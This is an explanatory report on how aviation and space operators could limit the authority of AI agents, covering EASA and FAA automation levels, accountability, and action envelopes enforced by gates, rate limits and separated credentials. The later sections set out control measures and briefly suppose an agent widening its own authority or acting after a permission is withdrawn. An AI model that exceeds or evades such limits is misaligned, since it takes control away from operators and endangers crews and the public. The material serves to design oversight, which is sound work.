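# Limits on the authority of AI agents in aviation and space operations

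## Who gives commands in flight, air traffic control and space operations

Long-established rules and practices determine who may give instructions in flight, air traffic control and space operations. AI agents are now starting to be used in this work. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, unlike a model that answers a single question and leaves the user to act. An agent needs some authority to act if it is to be of much use, but the organisations that run aircraft and spacecraft have good reason to limit that authority. Where they can set the limits depends on who already holds authority and how much time there is to undo a wrong instruction.

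The operator is the organisation responsible for a flight, a traffic sector, a spacecraft or a ground system. The supervisor is the pilot, remote pilot, controller, dispatcher or flight controller on duty there who can approve, veto or take over. Some supervisors hold command authority, the recognised power to issue an instruction that an aircraft, a crew or a spacecraft will carry out. This authority comes with the post and depends little on who is best informed, so a meteorologist who knows exactly where a storm is still cannot order an aircraft to turn.

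### Aircraft

The pilot in command makes the final decisions on an aircraft. In the United States, the federal regulation *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR) makes that pilot "the final authority" on the aircraft's operation and lets the pilot break flight rules as far as an emergency requires. A remote pilot has the same role but works from the ground, through a command-and-control (C2) data link.

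Air traffic controllers are not on board the aircraft, but their instructions bind its pilot. A clearance is a controller's permission to fly a given route or height. eCFR's *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* allows a pilot to deviate from a clearance if the controller amends it, if there is an emergency, or if the aircraft's collision avoidance system calls for a manoeuvre.

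TCAS, a collision-avoidance system, tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and, when it computes that a collision may be close, issues a "resolution advisory" such as an order to climb or descend. Pilots must follow these advisories at once, even when they contradict air traffic control, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025). Aviation therefore already gives automation limited command authority, for one purpose and for a matter of seconds, usually while a pilot is still flying the aircraft.

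Pilots have very little time to respond to collision warnings. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European body that coordinates air traffic management, gives a time threshold for an advisory that ranges from 15 seconds before closest approach at low altitude to 35 seconds at cruising height. The logic assumes that the pilot takes five seconds to react, so at the lowest threshold a third of the time passes before the aircraft begins to move. Terrain warnings leave somewhat more time. *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems*, from the business aviation association NBAA, puts look-ahead cautions and warnings at 30 to 120 seconds before a predicted conflict with the ground.

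### Traffic sectors

Controllers divide airspace into sectors, each managed by one controller or a small team. They give pilots mandatory instructions, mostly by voice radio, and agree with neighbouring sectors on where and at what height each aircraft will cross the boundary. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), trainees at NATS, the main British air traffic service, must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each would close a gap of 5 nautical miles in 20 seconds.

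Controllers therefore have to anticipate conflicts minutes ahead. Ground software compares radar tracks and raises an alarm when two of them converge, giving up to two minutes' warning, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership. A person still decides what to do. Carvell and colleagues write that existing tools predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts but do not suggest a solution.

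### Spacecraft and their control centres

A robotic spacecraft has no pilot, so its chain of command is in a control room on the ground. At the European Space Agency (ESA), spacecraft controllers operate the spacecraft by following procedures that engineers write. A spacecraft operations manager is responsible for all of the mission's operations, and a flight operations director takes charge during critical phases such as launch and early orbit.

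At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a person called the "Ace" sends commands to spacecraft by radio through the large antennas of the Deep Space Network. If something looks wrong and the Ace can rule out a false indication, the Ace then follows a response plan that the project approved beforehand.

Spacecraft receive most commands in planned sequences, which they store and carry out over days or weeks. NASA's *Chapter 15*, on the cruise phase of a mission, rates these as typically less risky than commands sent in real time, because teams debate, check and simulate a sequence before sending it. Someone sending a real-time command in a hurry may pick the wrong file from a set with similar names or mistype the command, so some projects forbid typing commands straight to the spacecraft. An AI agent that writes sequences in minutes would save a great deal of labour, but the safety of a sequence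 comes largely from the slower work of reviewing and simulating it, which would have to keep up with the agent.

On crewed flights, commands also go to the crew by voice. In NASA's *Mission Control* (2025), a podcast episode about the International Space Station, flight director Garrett Hehn and capsule communicator Amy Dill explain that the flight director makes the decisions and only the capsule communicator relays them to the crew. The capsule communicator speaks with the flight director's assent, which may be just a nod. Hehn says they take this care because nobody can take back a call that the astronaut has heard and probably started acting on.

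In space, some mistakes become permanent much faster than others. When a collision in Earth orbit looks likely, people have time to debate what to do. NASA starts planning an avoidance manoeuvre about three days before closest approach and commits to it between one day and half a day before. An early manoeuvre needs less fuel, but many of the alarms fade as tracking improves, so a manoeuvre often turns out to be unnecessary if NASA waits.

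Controllers lose the chance to intervene as distance grows. *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, from the AI company Anthropic, gives the signal time to Mars as about twenty minutes in December 2025. A controller who sees a rover heading for trouble is seeing where it was twenty minutes earlier, and an order to stop takes another twenty minutes to arrive. In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out. The delay is longer at Saturn. In NASA's *Space Ace*, Michael Staab, who worked the Ace console for the Saturn probe Cassini, recalls seeing a first command register on the spacecraft about three hours after sending it.

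### Ground systems

Some of the most important systems never communicate with a pilot or a spacecraft. Before a flight enters European airspace, its operator files a flight plan with a central computer service, which passes the plan on to the control centres along the route. EUROCONTROL set up the service, which runs under the authority of EUROCONTROL's Network Manager, according to *ENR 1.10 Flight planning* (2026), guidance from the Albanian air traffic service, Albcontrol. The FAA's *Europe*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, describes the service as the sole source of this flight-plan information for controllers in the participating countries. The plans pass between computers, and a person may not look at a given plan until the aircraft is on its way.

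A fault in flight-plan processing can take hours to disrupt traffic. When NATS lost its automatic processing on 28 August 2023, it had about four hours of processed plans in store, BTW Media reported, and a manual fallback designed for about 60 plans an hour, against an initial traffic limit of 360 flights an hour. There was no immediate danger of collision, but NATS responded by cutting traffic further as the stored plans aged. An agent with the power to edit or reject flight plans could cause similar disruption without issuing an instruction to any aircraft.

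### What an AI agent adds to older automation

All four settings have used automation for decades, some of it very sophisticated. ACAS Xa, the designated successor to the current collision avoidance system, evaluates roughly ten million possible future states of the two aircraft every second and finds the best action in a numeric table. EUROCONTROL stresses that the same inputs always give the same outputs. The calculations are complex, but each output is one of a short list of advisories. Engineers can write down that list and run the system on recorded radar tracks to see when it issues each advisory.

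An agent composes new sequences of actions. To get an aircraft around a storm, it might combine a turn, a climb, a request to the controller and a second turn in an order nobody has tried before. When Anthropic's model Claude planned two drives for the Perseverance rover, it wrote new commands in the rover's programming language, and engineers simulated and reviewed the commands before sending them.

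Even if the agent were deterministic and returned the same plan for the same situation every time, there would be far too many situations and plans to list and test in advance. To control the agent, either somebody has to check each plan before it takes effect or the operator has to restrict what any plan can do. Most designs will need some of both, and the mix depends on how much authority the agent has.

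### Four degrees of authority

A cargo aircraft might be cruising toward a line of thunderstorms. An AI agent on board has weather data, a connection to the flight-management computer and a data link to air traffic control. It works out a detour that adds nine minutes to the flight. Four things could happen next.

1. **The agent recommends.** It shows the pilot the detour and the extra fuel. A recommendation has no effect until a person, or another authorised system, releases it. Here the pilot asks for the clearance and enters the new route by hand.
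2. **The agent acts after approval.** The pilot presses one key. The agent requests the clearance, loads the route once the controller agrees, and the aircraft turns. The pilot has judged the plan but no longer carries out the steps, and so loses the chance to spot an error while typing it in.
3. **The agent acts unless vetoed.** It announces the detour and goes ahead after, say, 60 seconds. Silence now counts as consent, and a pilot who is busy with a cargo-door warning consents without knowing it.
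4. **The agent acts within limits and reports.** It makes any detour that meets conditions the operator set beforehand, and tells the pilot afterwards. The pilot can still take over. But much of the judgement has moved away from the flight deck, to the people who wrote the conditions months earlier.

Regulators have their own automation scales, with different names and divisions. Any such scale must be read together with the agent's place in the chain of command. Suppose the same agent works in the airline's dispatch office and sends out reroutes without asking the dispatcher. Each reroute is still only a proposal to the cockpit, because the captain is in command of the aircraft during flight under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). If the agent worked at a controller's desk, the same reroute would be an instruction that pilots have to obey.

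For satellites that plan their own manoeuvres, NASA's handbook on avoiding collisions in orbit already advises operators to tell US Space Command, which tracks objects in orbit, how much ground controllers know before a manoeuvre and whether they can override it. This is close to describing the difference between the third and fourth degrees. If an agent acts unless vetoed, controllers need both advance notice and the ability to override it in order to use their veto.

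In a talk that Aerospace America (2026) reported, Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, said that a person can delegate authority to a machine and revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. Pritchett criticized current designs for letting automation act freely while a human watches for rare failures, which people do poorly. If this is right, the upper degrees of automation cannot rely heavily on a human supervisor, and more of the protection has to come from limits fixed in advance.

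### Limits and safe states

An action envelope is the set of actions an agent may take without asking, with the conditions and limits attached to each. The storm agent's envelope might include only sideways changes to the route, not changes to height, speed or destination. The agent could still recommend diverting to another airport.

One kind of limit is a precondition, a fact about the vehicle, traffic or mission that the system must confirm before it acts. Before a detour, for example, the controller must have cleared the new route and the aircraft must have enough fuel to fly it. Existing automation has preconditions too. The current collision avoidance system does not issue resolution advisories against aircraft that do not report their altitude, and it issues none very close to the ground.

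A rate limit caps how often or how fast the agent may take an action. A limit of one reroute every twenty minutes would stop rapidly changing weather data from sending the aircraft back and forth. EUROCONTROL lists comparable delays in the current collision avoidance system, which waits at least ten seconds before weakening an advisory.

A rate limit restricts how often an AI agent can act, but not the total effect of its actions. Six small detours may each be harmless and far enough apart to comply with the limit, but together leave the aircraft short of fuel. A cumulative limit caps the total effect of repeated actions, such as the extra distance flown.

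If the agent reaches a limit or stops working, the system needs a safe state, which is a condition it can reach and hold for a known time without further instructions. Spacecraft have a safe mode, typically with power secured, attitude stable and the radio ready to receive commands from Earth, and a probe can often stay in it while engineers work out what went wrong. An aircraft in flight can hold a safe state only as long as its fuel lasts. Controllers also build a safe state into the traffic they direct. Carvell and colleagues describe a technique taught to controllers that aims to keep aircraft separated even if no further instruction comes. It would be sensible to require a safe state of an agent as well.

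### Kinds of evidence

Whether such limits work in practice depends partly on law, partly on engineering and partly on how people behave when they are tired, so assessing them takes several kinds of evidence. Rules and standards establish what an operator may do, but not whether it is safe. Design theory can prove that a monitor keeps a vehicle inside its limits, as long as the assumptions about sensors and physics hold. In simulators, researchers can put agents and supervisors through emergencies that nobody would stage for real, though only those that somebody thought to write. Service records come from real operations, but cover only systems that operators trusted enough to deploy. Accident investigations give the most detailed account of causes, but seldom cover the occasions when a limit or an alert supervisor prevented a crash.

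## What rules and standards allow an automated system to decide

The binding rules on who decides in flight assume that a person does, and the documents that deal with AI directly are so far proposals or non-binding guidance. European regulators already apply some of this guidance when they certify individual products, so operators have reason to read these documents closely.

### EASA's levels of AI

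EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, sorts AI systems by how much authority they take from the "end user", the person who uses the system and normally supervises it. Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on AI, from March 2024, defines authority as the ability of either the system or the end user to decide without the other's approval.

Authority in EASA's sense is narrower than command authority. An AI tool that suggests headings to a controller has no authority in EASA's sense, but once the controller reads a suggestion out over the radio, the pilot has to obey it.

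| Level | What the AI system does | Authority of the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | – |
| 1A | Helps a person take in or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps a person choose between options | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions automatically under a person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Makes some decisions and carries them out under supervision | Partial |
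| 3A | Decides and acts, while a person can override it after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no end user involved | None |

Level 0 appears in a paper that EASA (2026) wrote for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, but not in Issue 02.

At Level 2A, which EASA calls "cooperation", the system may decide and act, but the pilot can check every decision and intervene in every action. In EASA's example, the system continues an automatic landing at decision height, and the pilot can still go around. At Level 2B, "collaboration", the system takes over some decisions, shares its assessment of the situation with the pilot, and can redistribute tasks between them during the flight. The example is a virtual co-pilot that talks with the human pilot of an aircraft with a reduced crew.

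Advanced automation begins at Level 3A, where the supervisor can override the system only after an alert and only where safety requires it. At Level 2, a person must be able to step in on any decision or action. EASA gives the example of someone who oversees a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight when an alarm goes off. The supervisor now waits for an alarm instead of watching the system, so the remaining authority is of little use if nothing detects the problem.

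The agent that reroutes a cargo aircraft around a storm could fall under several levels, and the classification is not always clear. If it only recommends a detour, it is at Level 1B. If it flies the detour after the pilot presses a key, it is probably at 2A, because EASA puts the automatic execution of a plan there even when a person made the decision. However, a note elsewhere in Issue 02 allows some automatic action at Level 1, so the document is not entirely consistent. An agent that reports its detours afterwards could be at 2B or 3A, depending on whether the pilot can follow and interrupt each detour as it happens.

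The agent that proceeds unless the pilot vetoes it within 60 seconds is harder to classify. EASA's definitions depend on the end user's *capability* to monitor and intervene. If the pilot spends those 60 seconds on a cargo-door warning, nobody is overseeing the agent, but it still counts as Level 2, with full oversight, because the pilot could have intervened.

EASA tells applicants who are unsure of a system's level to assume the higher one. It also gives each system a single fixed level, based on the most authority the system can have. An agent that normally recommends detours but can reroute the aircraft by itself in an emergency is therefore classified by its ability to reroute. This seems sensible, and it gives developers a reason to remove powers that the agent would rarely use.

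### How far the European rules have got

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law, so the Act's requirements are to be applied to aviation through aviation rules. EASA is doing this work under rulemaking task RMT.0742, whose terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, link it directly to the Act.

The first result was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025 and describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it gives the industry technical guidance in line with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, writes that its standards cover systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them, which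 matches Levels 1 and 2. EASA told the aviation training publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that the proposal classifies systems by their level of authority and then adjusts the requirements according to the effect on safety.

EASA also told Halldale that it would not allow certified systems to keep learning in operation. Developers would have to train a new version offline and introduce it through a controlled, documented change. This clearly excludes a model that retrains itself between flights. It is less clear how this applies to an agent whose model never changes but which keeps written notes from one flight and acts on them during the next.

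NPA 2025-07 is generic, and a second proposal is supposed to connect it to the existing regulations for each part of aviation. EASA planned to publish the second proposal in 2026. Ryan reported on 10 September that EASA had yet to respond to comments on the first proposal and that the second was still to come. There was no sign of it by early December. Until it takes effect, airlines have a draft description of trustworthy AI but no matching requirement in their existing operating rules.

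The Concept Paper has gone further than the proposed rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3 and extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. EASA writes that Level 3 opens the way to operations in which the human is "either remotely present, or not present". Consultation closed on 12 August, and Issue 03 does not seem to be final. EASA's consultation page still called it "Proposed Issue 3" on 5 December, but this is weak evidence because agencies often leave such pages up.

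*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post from mefby, summarises the opening chapters of Issue 03 and describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. Under "remote oversight", a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. Under "delegated oversight", independent software emulates a human supervisor. According to mefby, EASA intends both to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight. If the final version keeps this idea, software would count as human oversight, which would be a considerable step. Delegated oversight resembles run-time assurance, in which a simple trusted monitor overrules a complex function, and which the standards body ASTM already covers in its standard F3269. But a simple monitor can only check for dangers its designers thought of, and people are in the cockpit largely to handle dangers the designers did not think of.

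EASA looks at two things, authority and criticality. Criticality is how bad a failure would be, and it determines how rigorously the developer has to show that the software works. For airborne systems, the scale of assurance levels starts at A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. In Issue 02, EASA wrote that it would at first accept no machine-learning component at level A or B, or at the two highest levels of the corresponding scale for air traffic software. It set a stricter limit for models that learn from unlabelled data, which it would accept only at level D. So an agent with a lot of authority over something fairly harmless may be easier to approve than one that only advises on something critical.

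mefby reports that Issue 03 would loosen this somewhat. A system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never where failure would be catastrophic. Certification has traditionally counted only the harm a system does when it breaks, so this would be the first time that an AI system got credit for accidents it prevents.

The concept papers are not binding by themselves, but EASA has applied the first two to certification projects through "special conditions", which are requirements a regulator writes for one product when the general rules do not cover its novel features. The guidance then becomes effectively binding on that product's manufacturer.

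Approvals at the higher levels may be a long way off. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects to approve no Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, and expects 3B systems in 2050. Those dates are second-hand and look very slow next to the recent pace of AI, but they may be right, because certification depends less on what the software can do than on how much anyone can prove about it. Some developers are staying at the lowest levels. One finalist in a contest that EASA held in September, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews compare options, and Ryan quotes the company as saying that "the pilot remains the decision-maker."

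### The American approach

The FAA starts from the task. In the FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), what a designer automates is always a specific task or set of tasks, never "the aircraft", and each task falls into one of four categories:

- **Assistive** automation helps the pilot perform the task.
- **Supervised** automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it, ready to take over.
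- **Alternative** automation can perform the task without supervision, but perhaps not in all conditions. In the rest, the pilot does it.
- **Autonomous** automation performs the task without supervision, and the pilot has no means of performing it.

In the autonomous category, nobody can intervene, so the automation must reliably find and carry out the right behaviour in "all possible operational conditions". That seems very hard to demonstrate for an agent that composes its own plans, but it is much more plausible for a narrow task, such as keeping the aircraft level.

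The two regulators give nearly opposite advice on how finely to divide an agent's work. EASA warns applicants against dividing a system into small functions, because some of them would then get too high a level. The FAA says it may be necessary to break a large task such as navigation into smaller ones before setting requirements. For the storm agent, the FAA's method would separate reading the weather, calculating the fuel, requesting a clearance and loading the route, and each task could have its own category. This is more precise than a single level for the whole agent, but it depends on knowing the tasks in advance, and one of the main attractions of an agent is that it can put together a sequence nobody listed.

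They also disagree about terminology. EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming", while the FAA tells designers to avoid "teaming" and "assistant", arguing that automation is "a tool, not a person" and that personifying it gives people a false idea of what it can do. The FAA has a point, since a pilot who thinks of the software as a colleague may expect it to mention a strange smell or a nervous voice on the radio, as a person would. But a system that negotiates tasks in ordinary speech will feel like a colleague even if designers avoid those words.

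The FAA offers its framework as "an initial step" and a common vocabulary for discussing approvals. The framework has no legal force of its own, and neither does the work of AC377, ASTM's committee on aviation autonomy. The FAA cites ASTM's terminology report as an example of describing automation by function instead of by level.

The federal rule on the pilot in command, 14 CFR 91.3, is binding and makes that pilot "directly responsible" for the aircraft's operation, with no exception for automated decisions. US regulations also define operational control as authority over starting, conducting or ending a flight. An AI agent in an airline's dispatch office that could launch or cancel flights would be exercising some of that control. The FAA's four categories are of little help with such an agent because they describe how a *pilot* shares tasks with automation.

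### Levels of autonomy in space

European space projects use another scale. The standard ECSS-E-ST-70-11, on how to make spacecraft operable, has four levels of autonomy for carrying out a mission. At E1, the ground controls the spacecraft in real time, and the spacecraft can do little by itself except keep itself safe. At E2, it runs a schedule of commands that the ground prepared. At E3, it adapts its operations to events on board. At E4, it receives goals and replans its activities to meet them.

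This scale measures how much of the planning happens on board, not how much of it a person approves. Claude planned its drives for the Perseverance rover on Earth, so the rover's level of onboard autonomy would have been the same even if engineers had sent the commands unchecked. A space operator that wants to limit an agent in the control room will therefore need other rules, probably its own procedures for reviewing and releasing commands.

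ECSS standards bind a project when the customer buying the spacecraft writes them into the contract. The customer can tailor them to the mission, and so has a large influence on how much autonomy the spacecraft will have.

### Whether AI should have any authority

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' associations across Europe, wants AI to support people and never to decide. It told Halldale that humans must remain "the sole decision-making authority", and it warned against any framework that people could interpret as giving AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical work. That seems to include Level 2B, which gives the system partial authority. ECA and its global counterpart, the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), have also campaigned together against flying airliners with fewer pilots, and EASA's example of Level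 2B is a virtual co-pilot for a reduced crew. The unions have jobs at stake as well as safety.

ECA's principle is stricter than current practice. Pilots must already follow a collision-avoidance advisory when it contradicts the controller, so the software overrides the controller for a few seconds. ECA could fairly reply that this software chooses from a short list of advisories and that engineers can trace each choice. Its objection to AI is strongest on traceability. It warns that an AI system outside the conditions it can handle may invent a solution without alerting the user, and it considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work.

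Limiting AI to a supporting role would not solve that problem. An invented recommendation can mislead a tired pilot about as badly as an invented action, and it may be no easier to spot. A recommendation does give the pilot time to check it, but how much that helps depends on whether pilots check what the software recommends or mostly accept it.

Amy Pritchett argues that people can delegate authority to a machine but not responsibility for the outcome, which raises a problem for the higher EASA levels. Under Issue 02, the end user remains accountable for everything at Level 2, and EASA considers this unchanged from current practice. But if a virtual co-pilot makes forty small decisions during an approach and the pilot has time to check only five, the pilot is still accountable for all forty. That may have been reasonable when the other thirty-five came from a trained human co-pilot who could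 also lose their licence.

Issue 02 deferred the question of accountability for Level 3. EASA had still not answered it in September 2026, when it suggested in its conference paper that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision "in the case of advanced automation".

Under American law, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft's operation. Yet the FAA acknowledges that once a task is autonomous, it becomes "difficult, or impossible" for the pilot to manage situations that the designers did not foresee. A pilot could therefore be responsible for a task that the aircraft gives the pilot no way to perform. The FAA's framework helps by also making the manufacturer responsible for designing systems that do their job and the airline responsible for supporting the pilot, but it does not change the rule that the pilot is directly responsible.

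Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong describes the same gap in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026). A person may be formally responsible, Yi writes, without the time, information or technical means to control what happens. Yi proposes that accountability follow the whole chain of decisions, from the designer who set the system's objectives to the supervisor who was supposed to intervene.

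This would probably work as law. Companies already answer for harm that no single employee controlled, and a court could hold somebody responsible after a crash. It would do much less during the flight, because neither the designer nor the airline's management can take over when a collision warning leaves 15 seconds. Legislation could therefore settle who pays and who explains afterwards, but control during the flight requires either giving the supervisor a real chance to intervene or limiting the agent tightly enough that intervention matters less.

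Some military writers worry about the opposite mistake, that operators will treat every unexpected act by an agent as an error and so lose what agents are good for, which is finding solutions people would have missed. This concern has some merit, because a storm agent that may only fly detours a dispatcher would have thought of is little more useful to the airline than a list of detours.

The argument for allowing surprising behaviour is weaker in shared airspace than on a battlefield. A military commander may want to surprise an opponent, but an air traffic controller keeps aircraft apart by knowing where each of them will be in five minutes. The FAA accordingly asks for automation whose behaviour is "predictable and unambiguous" from the pilot's point of view. Surprise and predictability conflict less if an agent can choose an unexpected route but must request a clearance in the usual way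 and then fly exactly what the controller cleared. Designers would then treat unexpected movements of the aircraft as faults, but not unexpected plans. Someone or something would still have to catch bad plans before the aircraft turns.

### What the operator has to settle

Some contingencies have detailed international rules. For instance, ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, has standards for the command and control (C2) link to a remotely piloted aircraft. But for most of an agent's ordinary work, the operator would have to write its own rules and persuade a regulator to accept them.

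A standard would have to specify which actions the agent may take alone. Yi's World Economic Forum article proposes sorting actions into those the operator automates, those a person must confirm, and emergency actions the system takes alone and people review afterwards. These categories are a proposal, not existing rules. The emergency category is likely to be the most difficult, because an agent that may act alone in an emergency also needs a rule for what counts as one. If the agent makes that judgement itself, it can in effect expand its own authority.

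The operator also has to decide when a permission lapses. A regulator might approve an agent for a particular model version, weather feed and kind of airspace, and any of these can change. EASA's plan for controlled updates would cover changes to the model. A weather feed that slowly gets worse is harder to handle, because it may not trigger a formal change.

The FAA expects operations in which a small group of people manages a larger group of aircraft, but its framework sets no limit on how many aircraft one person may supervise. An operator could meet the requirement that a person be able to intervene and still assign that person twenty drones, even if they could not watch them all at once.

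These documents are good evidence of what regulators permit, or soon will, but they provide little evidence that the permitted arrangements work. EASA writes in Issue 02 that experience of using its guidance in operation is limited, and that current machine learning may not yet be able to meet some of the guidance's objectives. EASA also wrote to the conference in September that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and advised authorities to ask whether the role a design gives the human is realistic in abnormal operations. An applicant's written answer will be a guess until someone tests how a pilot in a simulator responds when the agent makes a mistake.

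## How an action envelope is written and enforced

An operator that wants to let an agent act alone must write down what the agent may do, action by action, and build a mechanism to enforce those limits. Writing the limits is mostly engineering judgement. Enforcing them draws on computer security for the commands and on control engineering for vehicles that keep moving between commands. Methods from both fields are appealing in large part because the designer can treat the agent's model as a black box.

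### An envelope for a satellite agent

Suppose an agent in a control room helps run a small satellite in low Earth orbit. It can read telemetry (the measurements the satellite sends down), move a ground pass (a booked period of radio contact with a ground station), switch a heater, turn the spacecraft and fire a thruster. Its envelope might look like this, with invented but plausible numbers:

| | Read telemetry | Move a ground pass | Switch a heater | Turn the spacecraft | Fire a thruster |
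|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parameter range** | Any channel, last 24 hours | Listed stations, within 12 hours of the original time | Heaters 1–4, on for 5–20 minutes | Up to 60°, at up to 0.5° per second | Up to 0.05 m/s per burn |
| **Preconditions** | None | Station has confirmed the slot; two passes remain in the next 24 hours | Battery above 60%; temperature sensors agree | Camera stays 45° from the Sun; last turn has settled | Spacecraft points within 1° of plan; orbit data are fresh; no predicted collision |
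| **Rate limit** | 60 an hour | 2 a day | 4 an hour | 1 every 15 minutes | Burst of 3, refilling at 6 an hour |
| **Cumulative limit** | 50 MB a day | 24 hours of total shift a week | 30 minutes on per orbit | 180° per orbit | 0.1 m/s until a person resets it |
| **Reversible?** | Nothing to undo | Yes, unless someone takes the old slot | Yes, apart from the energy used | Yes, within minutes | No |
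| **Request expires** | At the end of the shift | 1 hour before the original pass | 5 minutes after the planned time | 2 minutes after the planned time | 10 seconds after the planned time |
| **Approver** | None | None; agent reports afterwards | None; agent reports afterwards | Flight controller, above 20° | Flight controller, for every burn |

The agent may not do anything that the table leaves out. Strictly speaking, burns and large turns are also outside the envelope, since the agent has to ask before doing them. The table lists them because their limits still apply after a person approves, which gives some protection against a tired flight controller as well as against the agent.

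Who approves an action depends mainly on whether anyone can undo it. A burn uses up fuel for good, and its effect grows with time. A burn of 0.05 m/s along the direction of travel changes the orbital period slightly, and after a day the satellite is about 13 km from where it would have been.

Some other entries follow from the satellite's orbit. *Satellite Intelligence* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a satellite in low Earth orbit typically spends about 30 minutes of each 90-minute orbit in the Earth's shadow, running on its battery. It can reach a given ground station only a few times a day, for up to about ten minutes each time. An agent that kept moving passes to better slots could leave the satellite out of contact for a day, even if each move looked harmless. The precondition for moving a pass therefore includes a count of the passes that remain.

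The entries for turning resemble a real case. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that pointed a CubeSat, a satellite about the size of a shoebox, at a target while keeping its sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun. When the team ran the network on the flight processor, connected to a simulator, it sent commands too often for the spacecraft to settle between turns, so they lowered the frequency. Before the test, a designer might easily have left out that rate limit.

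Any such table is likely to be incomplete. In *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026) describe a gate they built for factory equipment, a program that checks each command just before releasing it. The software that proposed an action also declared the conditions under which the action was valid. When the software omitted the condition that the production line was running, the gate released the restart command after every pause, because it checked only the declared conditions. When the operator made that condition mandatory for all restarts, the gate blocked all of these commands. An agent may usefully add preconditions, but it should not be able to remove the operator's.

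Limits on combinations of actions are harder to write. A satellite may be able to run its heaters for twenty minutes in the Earth's shadow, or turn its solar panels away from the Sun, without trouble, but doing both may run its battery down. The operator can add a precondition on the *predicted* battery charge, counting everything already in the queue, but has no general way to know that every harmful combination has been found.

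### Counting actions and adding up their effects

Software commonly enforces a rate limit with a token bucket. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and starts full. Each action uses one token, and new tokens arrive at a steady rate *r* until the bucket is full again. When the bucket is empty, the gate refuses the action. In any period *t*, the agent can therefore take at most

*b* + *rt*

actions. The burst *b* allows for a flurry of legitimate activity, and *r* sets the pace in the long run.

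For the thruster, *b* is 3 and *r* is six an hour. The agent can fire three times in quick succession, perhaps to correct a burn that fell short, and then once every ten minutes. That allows 3 + 6 = 9 burns in an hour, which add up to 0.45 m/s at 0.05 m/s each. In a day the agent could make 147 burns, or 7.35 m/s, without breaking the rate limit. With a cumulative cap of 0.1 m/s, it has to stop after two burns.

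The cap should add up the sizes of the burns, not the net change in speed, because two burns in opposite directions cancel out but use twice the fuel of one. If the cap resets automatically at midnight, the agent can make two burns just before midnight and two more within about ten minutes, and it can use 36.5 m/s over a year. An automatic reset in effect makes the cap another rate limit, so in the table a person has to reset it.

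The gate itself must also keep the count, in storage that the agent cannot access and that survives a restart. If two agents can fire the same thruster, they need to share one count.

Limiting a pass by number of actions is especially useful for agents that act very fast. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reports Parakhin's analysis of what happens when an operator withdraws a permission but the agent still holds an unexpired pass. The number of unauthorized actions grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the lifetime of the pass. With a one-minute pass, an agent that acts once a second could take 60 unauthorized actions, and one that acts a hundred times a second could take 6,000. If the agent has to renew the pass after every ten actions, it can take at most ten at either speed. This limit would matter a great deal for an agent that edits flight plans, though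 hardly at all for one that controls a thruster.

The tighter the limits, the more often somebody has to deal with an agent that has reached one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that asking for approval too often causes fatigue and leads people to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions. If a flight director resets the fuel cap every morning out of habit, the cap becomes a daily allowance again.

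### Keeping proposals apart from commands

None of these limits works if the agent can reach the transmitter directly. The agent's credentials therefore let it submit proposals, and only the gate holds the credentials that the transmitter accepts. An agent misled by a forged document can propose something foolish but cannot send it. Changing the limits requires separate credentials, which only the operator's staff should have. D'Agati and colleagues' prototype can restrict policy changes in this way, but it does not check the identity of the programs that propose actions or those that report the state of the plant. D'Agati and colleagues consider such checks a prerequisite for real use.

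Proposals should also come in a fixed form. The agent fills in a heater number, a duration and a start time instead of writing "warm up the battery a bit", and the gate rejects anything it cannot interpret. D'Agati and colleagues also reject extra fields that look harmless. If a program could request "reduce speed" as a fallback and the gate did not support it, the gate might send the original full-speed command while the program proceeded as if the slower one had been sent.

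For critical actions such as firing a thruster, the operator can require two commands. The first arms the thruster, and the second must follow within a short time to fire it. A single corrupted or misfiled message then cannot fire the thruster on its own. This protects mainly against accidents, because an agent that is mistaken about a burn will send both commands. To protect against bad plans as well, someone other than the agent has to release the second command.

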